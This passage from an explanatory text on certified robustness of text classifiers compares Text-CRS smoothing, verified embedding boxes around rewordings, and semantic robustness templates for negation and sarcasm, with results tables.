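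None of these methods guarantees an answer for every possible paraphrase. Neither does Wang and colleagues' CluCERT, which limits how many words the attacker can change.

### Regions of vector space

A certificate can instead cover a region of vector space, which contains infinitely many points and needs no list of sentences. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, use randomized smoothing to certify such regions for four kinds of edit, each with its own type of noise:

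| Edit | Random noise | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Changes to word vectors that favor close synonyms | Sum of absolute coordinate changes |
| Reordering words | Random reordering | Sum of absolute changes |
| Inserting words | Gaussian noise on the vectors | Straight-line distance |
| Deleting words | Random deletion | Number of deletions |

The radius for synonyms limits the sum of absolute changes across all words, so a radius of 1 allows two replacements of size 0.5. With straight-line distance, as in CISS and UniT, the same radius would allow four. The sum therefore limits many small changes more strictly, which fits the premise that changes in meaning add up.

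Text-CRS averaged 81.7% certified accuracy in tests involving five attacks, on AG News, IMDB and Amazon reviews. But its wider range of edits can change meaning in new ways. Reordering three neighboring words turns "The film was good, not boring" into "The film was boring, not good". No word has changed, but a certificate with a large enough radius would require the same label for both sentences.

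Casadio and colleagues build their regions from whole sentences. They generate variants of a sentence by adding typing errors, changing words or rewording it with a language model, and an encoder turns each variant into a single vector. They rotate the data so that a box will fit more closely around these vectors, draw the box, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere inside it.

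They compared these boxes with plain cubes of fixed size around each original sentence. A good region should be easy to verify and should also contain many new rewordings. The classifiers in this comparison had only standard training:

| Dataset and region | Regions verified | New rewordings inside the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions, small cubes | 88.7% | 1.95% |
| Chatbot questions, larger cubes | 0% | 38.5% |
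| Chatbot questions, boxes around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Medical questions, small cubes | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions, larger cubes | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical questions, boxes around rewordings | 50.1% | 28.7% |

A high share of the small cubes can be verified, but that figure is misleading on its own because the cubes contain almost no sentences besides the originals. The boxes around rewordings are a better compromise, especially for medical questions. Robust training and a more precise verifier raised the verified share of these boxes to 88.4%. But the new rewordings came from the same kinds of generator as those that defined the boxes, so real users' questions may fall outside the boxes more often.

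Encoding whole sentences lets the method account for interactions between words, but the box still contains points that freely combine the features of several rewordings, whether or not any sentence has that combination. A program can check whether a given sentence falls inside the box, but nobody can list all the sentences that do, so it is hard to say which edits the certificate covers.

The rewordings are another source of error. The language model turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which implies a much longer illness. Two annotators checked 50 rewordings from each dataset and judged that the original label still applied to 78% and 70% of the chatbot questions, and to 88% and 74% of the medical ones. They often disagreed about which rewordings had kept their label.

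Casadio and colleagues propose measuring such problems by the "embedding error", the share of regions that contain a sentence from the wrong class. It was at most 0.09%, or three regions out of 3,400. But the measure only covers sentences that came from the other class, and their rewordings. If a rewording of a chatbot question is no longer a chatbot question, it still helps define the box but isn't counted. So the low figure is compatible with the much higher error rates the annotators found.

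### Whether word substitution is the right target

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object to defining robustness by word substitutions at all. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" will also handle "the film was nice", but the certificate doesn't cover "an enjoyable thriller". They argue that research has concentrated on swapping symbols and neglected what people find important in language, such as negation and sarcasm.

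One alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule that generates new texts from an original. A classifier is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at most slightly below its usual accuracy. The rule may change the correct label. For example, a negation rule can turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the classifier then has to change its answer. This avoids a central weakness of certificates, which require the original label even when it has become wrong.

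To test the idea, they filled templates with words from short lists. They trained 20 networks of each of four types on SST-2, and accuracy averaged about 90%. On templates with negation, the averages were only 40% to 48%, no better than guessing. BERT did much better at 79%, probably because of its extensive pretraining.

They also tested networks trained with IBP, which did no better overall. The table gives average accuracy on the templates, where the IBP columns show how far each coordinate of a word vector could move during training:

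| Phenomenon and network | Standard | IBP, 0.001 | IBP, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Negation, convolutional | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Mixed sentiment, convolutional | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| Sarcasm, convolutional | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

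IBP helped convolutional networks handle negation but made fully connected networks worse at handling mixed sentiment. The sarcasm results for convolutional networks varied too much between training runs to show a clear effect. The experiment is only indirect evidence about synonym certificates, because it used regions around word vectors instead of synonym lists. Even the larger regions were very small compared with the whole set of word vectors, which was about 3.17 across.

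The templates also combine words freely, which creates sentences whose labels nobody has checked. One template, "This … movie is not … …", takes a genre, an intensifier and a negative word, and always has the label "positive". The word lists include "horror", "extremely" and "boring", so the template produces "This horror movie is not extremely boring", which is not clearly positive.

Semantic robustness gives an average over generated examples, while a certificate rules out every failure within its set. If a spammer can evade a filter only by swapping listed words, a valid certificate guarantees that the attack fails, even if the filter misclassifies sarcasm. The two approaches are compatible. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that replacing words with near neighbors can be one of the linguistic rules. A designer could also certify a classifier against synonyms and test it on negation.

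But the two goals can conflict in training. Chen and colleagues found that SAFER training made classifiers less sensitive to antonyms. One response is to verify a property other than an unchanged prediction. According to Casadio and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues (2020) used IBP to verify that a model doesn't become more confident when words are deleted from its input. That property penalizes a model for ignoring words, which a synonym certificate alone can't do.
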